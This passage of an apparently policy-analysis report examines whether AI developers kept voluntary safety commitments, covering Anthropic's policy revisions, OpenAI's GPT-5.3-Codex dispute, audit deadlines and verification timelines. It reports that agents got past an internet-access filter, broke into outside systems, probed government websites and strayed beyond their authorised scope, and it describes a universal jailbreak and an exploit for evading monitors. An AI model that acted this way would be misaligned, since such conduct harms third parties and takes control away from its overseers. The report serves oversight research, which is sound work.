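| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with the government |
| Testing models for dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every type of risk listed |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand the technology |
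| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | Most companies scored zero |

The strongest result is partly an artefact of including companies that don't make audio or images, though the eight that do still averaged 84 per cent. The weakest result, for weight security, is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract but higher in the detailed scores, only because Palantir gets full marks in the detailed scores and zero in the abstract's figure. Weight security is the weakest commitment by either figure.

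Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, while the other companies averaged 41 per cent. Membership may make companies more careful, or the large companies that belong to the Forum may publish more.

### What the scores leave out

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a breach. OpenAI got no point for an insider-threat programme, yet it mentions "Insider-Risk programs" in a document from February 2026. It may have started them after the study's cut-off date, or had them all along without disclosing them. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did, and some secrecy about security is sensible.

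A point also doesn't show that a measure works. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even where a company's other conduct counted against it, because "protecting children" has no agreed minimum.

The wording also makes it unclear what the companies had committed to do. The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The study reasonably scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, but some companies could argue that theirs was never covered. The commitment on model weights also makes little sense for companies that mostly use models built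 by others.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little, because the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 judgements, or about seven per company. OpenAI beat Anthropic by only one indicator. A bigger problem is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without signing. For example, all sixteen described their models' capabilities, but companies do that anyway to sell models.

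Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as completion, and that companies report their progress, for instance after six months. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each of its commitments. They also found that companies judged their own compliance too generously. Meta claimed to have met the promise on sharing information by publishing material about its models, which the researchers had already counted as public reporting.

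### The Seoul deadline

The commitments companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to judge because they had a deadline. Sixteen companies, only some of them from the earlier group, agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. According to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They were to publish safety frameworks explaining this by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

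A month after that summit, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had published a framework. Ten of them were original Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other six signatories (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) were not on the list, so at most ten of the sixteen met the deadline.

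The ten include xAI, which had published only a draft. The draft applied to models that xAI was not yet developing, and the company promised a revised version within three months. In May 2025, the watchdog group the Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed that date too. xAI published the final framework in August, about six months after the summit.

The total has barely changed since, if at all. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an early 2026 analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund again count twelve companies, including Anthropic. Their count covers all developers, so we can't tell from it whether any of the six missing signatories has delivered. New frameworks are also becoming weaker evidence of good faith, because California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish one since January 2026, and a company that publishes now may only be complying with the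 law.

### Anthropic reaches its first serious threshold

A framework requires little of a developer until a model reaches one of its thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was tested this way in May 2025, when the company could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the third safety level because it might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic released the model with safeguards that included classifiers to scan users' questions and the model's answers.

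Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success for the policy, because the need to comply pushed its staff to build better classifiers. That is plausible, since employees who know a launch depends on a safeguard have a strong reason to finish it. But the account is the company's own, and nobody can observe how good the classifiers would have been without the policy.

Anthropic had also weakened its third-level security standard slightly. Eight days before the release, it changed a footnote so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders or by insiders whom a state had compromised. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor, and the safeguards against weapons advice did not change. Still, the timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic would otherwise have failed to meet the standard.

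### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

The same policy contained a much more demanding promise. Anthropic wrote in the 2023 text, quoted by PC Gamer, that the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

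Many people read the pledge as unconditional, but it had an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace how the clause broadened. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic did little to correct the impression that the pledge was binding.

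Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the pledge. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. It promises unconditionally to keep its third-level protections, but has moved protection against theft by states to the recommendations. According to Slashdot's summary of a TIME article, Anthropic would now delay development only if Anthropic itself judged that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

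In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals. It will publicly grade its progress toward these goals but does not treat them as binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has the same main sections.

Anthropic also removed a lower threshold for AI systems that do AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold applies only to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic recommends that developers present a strong safety argument at that point, but does not commit to doing so.

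### Were Anthropic's reasons good ones?

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reports. The company also argued that if it fell behind less careful rivals, it would lose its ability to do safety research.

The company gave several other reasons:

- Its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which doesn't settle how dangerous they are, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.
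- Governments had not acted. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade them and other companies to require safeguards too.
- No company could meet the highest security standard alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which calls protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".
- The old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to pause, so its staff had a reason not to declare it.

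The old policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not build the required safeguards. The security argument therefore supports dropping the pledge only if pausing is worse than continuing without those safeguards, which depends on the argument about competition. The argument about ambiguous thresholds also depends on competition, since Anthropic had already shown with Opus 4 that it could act on uncertain evidence.

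So most of the case for dropping the pledge rests on competition, which the old escape clause already covered. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used the clause when a rival gave it reason to. Williams and Freund say this might have been worse, because the company would have had to argue that it was adding little to the danger, even if this was false. They prefer a developer that admits what it will not do, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

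Other observers were harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now disregard safety promises from AI developers. Williams and Freund share some of these worries. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and a report that risks are too high will attract less attention if the company deploys the model anyway. Rivals that copied the old policy may now weaken their own without becoming more transparent. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

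There is no public evidence that Anthropic trained a model in breach of the pledge before removing it. Anthropic announced the change openly before reaching the higher levels, so this was not feigned cooperation as defined earlier. But a pledge to stop is only useful if it stays in force until stopping requires a sacrifice, and this one did not. Anyone who relied on it, including employees who joined because of it and rivals who matched it, got less than the text had led them to expect.

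### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

One of OpenAI's promises had come due nineteen days earlier, on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI treated it as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company does not release such a model without safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI put in place the safeguards against misuse that it had promised, but they had limited effect. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran automated monitors over conversations, and required frequent users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a prompt technique that gets round the protections across many requests, in about ten hours. With repeated attempts, the jailbreak worked on 78 per cent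 of a set of forbidden tasks.

The dispute concerned a second set of safeguards, against misbehavior by the model, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that the framework required these safeguards for any model with High cyber capability, and that OpenAI had apparently released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. Breaching the framework would also violate SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the complaint as a possible first test of the statute.

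OpenAI answered that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the extra safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. In the system card, it conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

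OpenAI may have intended this reading all along, but it published the clarification in the same document that announced the model, so nobody outside the company could object before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

The evidence on autonomy was also thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and internal expert judgement. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had applied the misuse safeguards as a precaution, without proof that the model had High cyber capability. It did not take the same precaution with long-range autonomy, although it could not rule that capability out.

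OpenAI admitted that its monitoring of models used inside the company would not meet the framework's full standard. The monitors reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, so they could not prevent harm. If the Midas Project read the framework's wording correctly, OpenAI's admission means it did not meet the framework's requirements.

No public ruling or fine appears to have followed. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked, and the suit he brought against OpenAI in November rests on other laws. It is still undecided whether a developer may resolve an ambiguity in its own favour on launch day. Until a court or regulator decides, SB 53 gives developers less reason to write precise commitments.

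### When developers did hold back

In the summer of 2026, both companies slowed parts of their work. The Hugging Face attack in July had embarrassed OpenAI. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in other states wrote to the company, saying it had failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was in fact isolated.

Three days later, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach "critical" capability, the level above High, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also held back its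 largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days after starting that run, it began to release GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which again left the decision to OpenAI.

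The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations. It had also paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks.

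These episodes are evidence that a single company can restrain itself despite competition. Six months after Kaplan said that stopping would help nobody, Anthropic stopped part of its training without waiting for a rival to do the same. But the pauses whose length is known lasted weeks, and both companies had recent incidents to answer for. Fear of another breach, regulators or lawsuits could explain the decisions just as well as a commitment to safety.

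Most of the pauses were also not required by earlier promises. The closest to a promised pause is OpenAI's halt to some Astra work, because the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level. For the other pauses, neither company is known to have promised in advance that such an incident would trigger a pause of a given length, so outsiders could not have demanded them beforehand and cannot now say whether they were long enough.

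### Kept, late, redefined and dropped

The table sorts the cases and describes the evidence for each. It leaves out the 2023 commitments because they had no milestones clear enough to sort.

| Result | Case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | Seoul frameworks from up to nine companies | Published documents |
| **Kept** | Anthropic's third-level safeguards, after a small cut to the security standard | Mostly Anthropic's word; the cut is public |
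| **Kept** | OpenAI's misuse safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's account, which includes results from government testers |
| **Kept, apparently** | OpenAI's halt to some work on Astra | OpenAI's word only |
| **Kept late** | xAI's Seoul framework | Published documents |
| **Redefined** | OpenAI's misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | The framework and the system card |
| **Redefined** | Anthropic's threshold for automated research | Successive versions of the policy |
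| **Dropped** | Anthropic's pause pledge | Successive versions of the policy |
| **Not delivered by March 2025** | Seoul frameworks from six companies | METR's list |
| **Restraint without a specific promise** | OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's paused environments | The companies' word only |
| **Restraint without a specific promise** | The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Anyone can see that a model is not on sale; the reason comes from press reports of internal tests |

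Outsiders can document the broken and altered promises better than the kept ones. They can compare the old and new versions of a policy, but they can't see a training pause. If OpenAI had paused only some of the runs it said it would pause, customers and rivals would probably not have noticed.

The companies tended to keep undemanding promises and change those that could have stopped or delayed a model. Anthropic says it could manage the third-level safeguards but might not be able to meet the higher levels alone. This fits the earlier argument that the temptation to defect is largest in the last stages. A sceptic could reply that the demanding promises were also the oldest and vaguest, written by people who knew least about the models to come, so honest developers would have had to revise them too.

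These cases are not enough to determine which explanation is right or how often developers keep their word. They became known because a company announced something or a critic complained, so the table would miss a developer that quietly followed its framework or one that broke it undetected. Nearly all the threshold cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish a great deal, and a developer that never set a threshold cannot be caught ignoring one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including voluntary commitments, and offers the resulting patterns only as hypotheses because so few cases cannot establish causation. The same caution applies here, especially to forecasts about developers in China, because these cases barely cover them.

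## How long does it take before a promise has an outcome that can be checked?

The promises of September 2026 are too recent to classify as kept or dropped. The companies have produced some outputs, mostly contracts with evaluators, but hardly any outcomes. The table shows the dates so far, counted in days from each promise or law.

| Promise or law | First output | First checkable outcome |
|---|---|---|
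| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, 12 September 2026 | METR's team has access by 15 October (33 days) | The team's first findings, still to come |
| OpenAI's match, 12 September 2026 | Agreements with four assessors on 16 November (65 days) | Apollo's two reports, plausibly by spring 2027 |
| Accord: auditor, internal team and a process for controls, 29 September 2026 | Due by 31 December (93 days) | An auditor's findings on whether the controls work; no deadline |
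| Accord: minimum internal standards | Due by 31 January 2027 (124 days) | Fewer intrusions by models into other systems; no deadline |
| Accord: board committee | Companies "will aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027 (124 days) | Evidence that companies fixed what auditors found; no deadline |
| EU AI Act, in force 1 August 2024 | Duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 (366 days) | Evaluations and fines by the Commission, possible since 2 August 2026 (731 days) |
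| California SB 53, signed 29 September 2025 | Duties from 1 January 2026 (94 days) | A ruling on an alleged breach; none known |
| New York RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Duties from 1 January 2027 (about a year) | Nothing before 2027 |

### The December milestones

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories. The White House's statement, which CNA quotes, uses different verbs for different items. The companies "agreed" to do three things by 31 December: form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They "committed" to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January. But the statement says only that each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance with the Accord.

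The promise therefore uses its weakest verb for the only milestone at which anyone would review whether the company had met the others, so the company will not have broken its word if its committee first meets in March.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. It does, because outsiders can now say when a company is late. But all the milestones are outputs, and outsiders can't always tell whether a company has completed them. Anyone can see whether it has announced a process, but an internal team or internal standards are visible only if the company chooses to show them.

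The order is also odd, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards those auditors would presumably use. An auditor could spend January preparing, but is unlikely to reach a finding before the board committee meets.

OpenAI and Anthropic may not have to do anything new to meet the auditor milestone. OpenAI had signed its four agreements 17 days before the meeting and, ITPro reports, linked them to the Accord. METR had been inside Anthropic since October. Nobody has defined what counts as an auditor, and some of these arrangements don't fit the term well. Goodfire, for example, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. The public is therefore likely to learn more from the deadline about Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, if they name the auditors they hire.

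The government's new "Super Intelligence Force" also has a deadline: it is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from Trump's announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the last milestone. By then the task force will know whether the companies hired auditors, but probably not what the auditors found.

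### From access to a finding

Anthropic took about half as long to give METR access as OpenAI took to sign its agreements. This is mild evidence of Anthropic's readiness, although OpenAI had to negotiate with four organisations. The public learns little until the evaluators report.

METR's earlier work suggests that this takes about three months. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the danger of AI agents going rogue inside four companies, covered the month from 16 February. METR's *Featured Research* lists the report's publication date as 19 May, 92 days after that period began. In a separate pilot, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research examined how OpenAI monitors its agents. They started on 21 July and published on 22 October, 93 days later. METR's study of Anthropic's speed, described below, took 85 days from first access to publication.

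Three projects are a small sample, but they suggest that evaluators publish about three months after they arrive. On that basis, METR's embedded team at Anthropic would publish something in mid-January 2027. It could easily take longer, because the team's task is broader. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people with an employee's access will also have as many documents to read as an employee does, and will spend most of their time keeping up.

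UA.News reports that Apollo has not said when its four months at OpenAI begin. If they began on the day of the announcement, they would end in mid-March 2027, six months after Altman's pledge. Apollo is working in two stages and will publish two reports, so the first might appear sooner. Transluce does not plan to begin its second assessment until early 2027. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) notes that such work goes beyond the usual review shortly before a launch. That is an advantage, but it means the public will wait longer for an answer.

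A promise can remain unchecked even after evaluators publish their findings. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators had not verified the fixes when they published, 72 days after the exercise ended. The promised outcome is monitoring that agents can't evade, and the evaluators would need another visit to check it.

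### When the laws take effect

Once signed, a law can take effect as quickly as a voluntary promise. California's governor signed SB 53 exactly a year before the Accord, and the law's duties began 94 days later. Getting a law signed took longer, since he had vetoed a stricter bill a year before signing SB 53.

Large developers in California must publish safety frameworks and must report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general could seek penalties from the start. But the law does not require outside audits, so evidence of a breach has to come from the company, a whistleblower or a critic who reads its documents. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex came within weeks, and ten months later it has no known result.

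The European Union's AI Act left a year between the start of duties for providers of general-purpose models and their enforcement. The Commission has been able to fine these providers, or evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, only since August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This gives honest companies time to adapt, but for two years after the Act entered into force, nobody could compel an answer from companies that were not trying to comply.

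Developers' duties under New York's law begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted its law in 2026, so there is no record yet of how developers comply with it.

### What METR found about Anthropic's speed

METR has produced one real outcome measure. On 5 November, it estimated how fast Anthropic is improving its models, the rate Amodei wants the industry to control.

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key employees. To measure progress, it used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

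The scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. They attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they put AI's share at about 80 per cent, with a lot of uncertainty. In Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Employees answered the polls quickly, and making employees faster does not speed up the whole company by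 the same factor.

METR listed several reasons the result could be misleading. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. On the other hand, progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research.

People outside Anthropic can't check most of this. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state only that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating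 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster.

His second reason is serious, because a full explanation of the speed-up could make the race worse. But outsiders therefore have to trust METR for the best available measure of the pace of AI development. They could not have reached the same result from released models alone. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and including the newest data raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

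Getting this far also took a long time. In May, METR objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. METR published its measurement about nine months after that report. According to Scripps News, METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration then under way.

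The result is relevant to one of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed it. That is plausible but not certain, because the confidence interval is wide in both directions and AI's contribution alone would fall somewhat short of a doubling if it accounts for only 80 per cent of the acceleration. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its policy, "in the coming weeks".

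### Why this cannot yet test the call to slow down

Infobae's headline means that Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI. METR's data can't show that Amodei's call of 12 September was insincere, though readers could easily take the headline as evidence that it was.

Most of the measured acceleration happened before the call. METR compared the period since October 2025 with earlier years, and its access ended 47 days after Amodei's essay. Anthropic finished training one of the three new models in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. It had probably planned all three, and started at least two, before he wrote the essay.

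The measurement is also too imprecise to detect a recent change. About a year of data gave an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic had cut its pace by a quarter the day after the essay, nobody could have seen the difference in seven weeks of scores.

The company had not promised a particular speed either. Its only unilateral commitment was to admit evaluators. METR's study does not count towards that commitment, because McCandlish says the work began well before the commitment and is separate from it.

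The study is still useful as a baseline. METR could repeat it in late 2027 with the same index and the same access, and compare the year after the call with the year before. A lower figure would not prove restraint, since Anthropic might have run short of chips or ideas. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but was not confident about this. To tell restraint from difficulty, evaluators would also have to see the company's decisions, such as managers postponing a training run for safety reasons.

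### How far models advance in the meantime

METR also tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026 METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's later estimate of the doubling time, based on tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, was close to the four months given in Anthropic's June essay.

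If the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every four months, it grows by about a fifth in the 33 days that Anthropic took to admit METR, and by 45 per cent in the 65 days before OpenAI's agreements. It grows by 70 per cent between the signing of the Accord and the auditor deadline, and doubles by the end of January. If Apollo finishes in mid-March, models will by then manage tasks nearly three times as long as when Altman made his pledge, or more than four times as long if the doubling time is 89 days.

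These figures are rough. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The best models have reached that range, so the trend may have changed without anyone being able to measure it. A model's danger also doesn't increase in proportion to its time horizon.

Anthropic finished three internal models in about four months, so an assessment that takes three months may describe a model that staff have already replaced. Findings about a company's practices stay useful for longer. If evaluators discover that managers ignored a failed safety test, this matters even if the model is obsolete.

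### How nuclear inspectors decide how often to look

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has dealt with a similar problem for decades. It first estimates how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb, which it calls the conversion time. It then sets a "timeliness goal", the longest acceptable delay before inspectors detect that a significant quantity (8 kilograms for plutonium) is missing.

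| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a pure compound such as an oxide | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA's detection goals are a compromise, because inspections cost money and disrupt the plant. A state with plutonium metal could make bomb parts in 10 days, but the IAEA aims to notice a diversion within a month. It can also relax the goals for states that accept wider inspections and have given it no sign of undeclared activity. Still, inspectors visit the most dangerous material most often, and a state knows in advance roughly how long it could expect a diversion to go unnoticed.

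For AI, the nearest equivalent of conversion time is how long a cheat would need to train a forbidden model. The next table gives this time for Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| Training compute | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP, above which the EU presumes systemic risk | 29 days | 3 days |
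| 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model | 10 months | 29 days |

Monthly inspections could catch a run at California's threshold on 100,000 chips, but only shortly before it finished. They would almost certainly miss a run at MIRI's limit, which a cheat could complete in less than a day. A treaty with a limit that low would need continuous monitoring or strict control over who has the chips. Better algorithms would shorten training times further, so the treaty's members would have to recalculate them regularly.

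A finished model, like plutonium metal and unlike uranium ore, needs little further work before it can be used to do harm. A developer that has already trained a dangerous model can copy it or start using it within hours, and no practical schedule of visits would be frequent enough to catch this in time. For such models, inspectors would have to keep watch over the places where the weights are stored and used.

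An agreement could also lengthen the conversion time. The American government estimated that the 2015 nuclear deal extended the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb from two or three months to at least a year, mainly by cutting its centrifuges and its stockpile. An AI agreement could similarly limit how many chips a member may connect in one cluster. In the table, reducing a cluster from 100,000 chips to 10,000 gives inspectors ten times as long.

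The Accord has no equivalent of a timeliness goal. A deadline of 31 December sets when a company should have an auditor, but not how soon the auditor should notice a failure. The companies could set their own timeliness goal by working out how quickly an agent could do serious damage after a control fails, and requiring their monitoring to raise the alarm before then.

### How long verification hardware would take

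Most of the equipment needed for continuous monitoring is not ready. The simplest kind checks where a chip is. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location checks on advanced chips for export. It would allow another six months to finish assessing further security features, then up to two years to require them, or three years in all. Legislators set these deadlines, so they are not engineering forecasts, but the first looks achievable, since Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had already built optional location software for its customers.

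Proving what a chip has computed, without revealing the company's secrets, is much harder, and the devices in the six-layer design described earlier could be years away.

Installing monitoring devices also takes time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling about every ten months. If that continued and every new chip contained a monitoring device, the devices would cover half of the total after ten months, 90 per cent after 33 months and 99 per cent after five and a half years, ignoring chips that owners retire. Partial coverage might be enough for a pact with a high compute limit, but a low limit would require inspectors to find the old chips too and either fit devices to them or shut them down.

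Human inspectors can start much sooner than verification devices. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987 and were inspecting each other's bases by July 1988. The network of stations designed to detect nuclear tests is still not quite complete, three decades after states began signing the test-ban treaty in 1996. Politics explains much of that delay, since the treaty has never entered into force. But governments that want a working check on AI within a year would do better to begin with inspectors and chip counts, and add the devices as they become available.

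## How can stalling be told from honest delay?

Inspectors can establish that a developer missed a milestone, but they can't observe whether it ever intended to meet it. Governments and rivals have to infer intent from the developer's conduct. A developer that plans to defect knows they are watching, so it will often behave well at first.

### Why a party that means to defect cooperates first

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, modelled a monopolist that faces possible competitors in one market after another. If a competitor enters, the monopolist can share the market or start a price war. An ordinary monopolist loses money by fighting. If everybody knows this, it shares the last market, and it shares all the earlier ones too, by the same backward reasoning described earlier for the last stage of a pact.

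Kreps and Wilson then let the competitors suspect that the monopolist might be a "strong" type, which gains from fighting. An ordinary, "weak" monopolist now has a reason to fight too, because if it gives in once, everyone knows it is weak and all later competitors enter.

In their main example, the competitors start with a 10 per cent suspicion that the monopolist is strong, and each enters if it expects a fight less than half the time. The game then goes as follows:

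1. While more than four markets remain, even a weak monopolist would certainly fight, so competitors stay out.
2. With three markets left, a competitor enters. A weak monopolist fights with a probability of one in three. If the competitors see a fight, their suspicion rises from 10 to 25 per cent.
3. If another competitor enters the next market and meets a fight, the suspicion rises to 50 per cent.
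4. In the last market, a weak monopolist always gives in.

The initial suspicion can be tiny. Even if it is only one in a thousand, competitors stay out while more than ten markets remain.

For a staged commitment, the strong monopolist is like a sincere developer, and the weak one is like a developer that would rather defect. This is only an analogy because the model is about toughness, although Kreps and Wilson note that players may also want a reputation for being "benevolent". The analogy suggests that good behaviour, even when repeated, does not help an observer tell the two types apart in stages where both would behave well. The later stages are informative because a feigning developer is then tempted to stop behaving well.

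The analogy fails in one important respect. A single concession proves that a monopolist is weak, because a strong one never gives in, but sincere developers sometimes miss deadlines, so a single miss does not prove that a developer is stalling.

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies a situation closer to this one, in which an agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other agent can show that it is reliable only through its actions. It therefore benefits from building a reputation for being useful and accurate, and sometimes from exploiting the trust it has earned.

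Suppose a developer is feigning cooperation, and its good reputation is worth $200 million a quarter because regulators leave it alone. At a discount factor of 0.9 a quarter, keeping that reputation from the next quarter on is worth $1.8 billion today. Ignoring the cost of later steps, the developer would take any step that costs less than $1.8 billion rather than be found out, and would break its word only to gain more than that. An observer who sees it spend $500 million on safety has therefore not yet learned much about its intentions.

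### Cheap promises and costly signals

A promise doesn't help distinguish a sincere developer from a feigning one if both would make it equally readily. Most public statements about safety provide almost no evidence of sincerity, because either kind of developer can publish one in an afternoon. Even a burdensome commitment is informative only if it burdens a feigning developer more than a sincere one.

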